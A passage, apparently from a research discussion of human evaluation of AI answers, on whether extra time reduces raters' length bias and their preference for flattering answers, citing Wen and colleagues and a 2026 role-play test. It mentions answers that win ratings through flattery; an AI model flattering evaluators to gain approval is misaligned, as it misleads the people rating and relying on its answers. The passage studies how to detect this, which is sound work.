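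There is little direct evidence on how much bias it removes. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers for the reading task from people who had no time limit, but did not test whether a longer limit would have protected their own evaluators. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing ability, asked raters to apply detailed criteria and justify every choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. But the answers were short and similar in length, so length bias had little chance to appear.

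Extra time is also unlikely to change the vote of a rater who sees that an answer is flattering and likes it. A targeted test with an outside standard of correctness is more useful for detecting flattery than giving raters more time.
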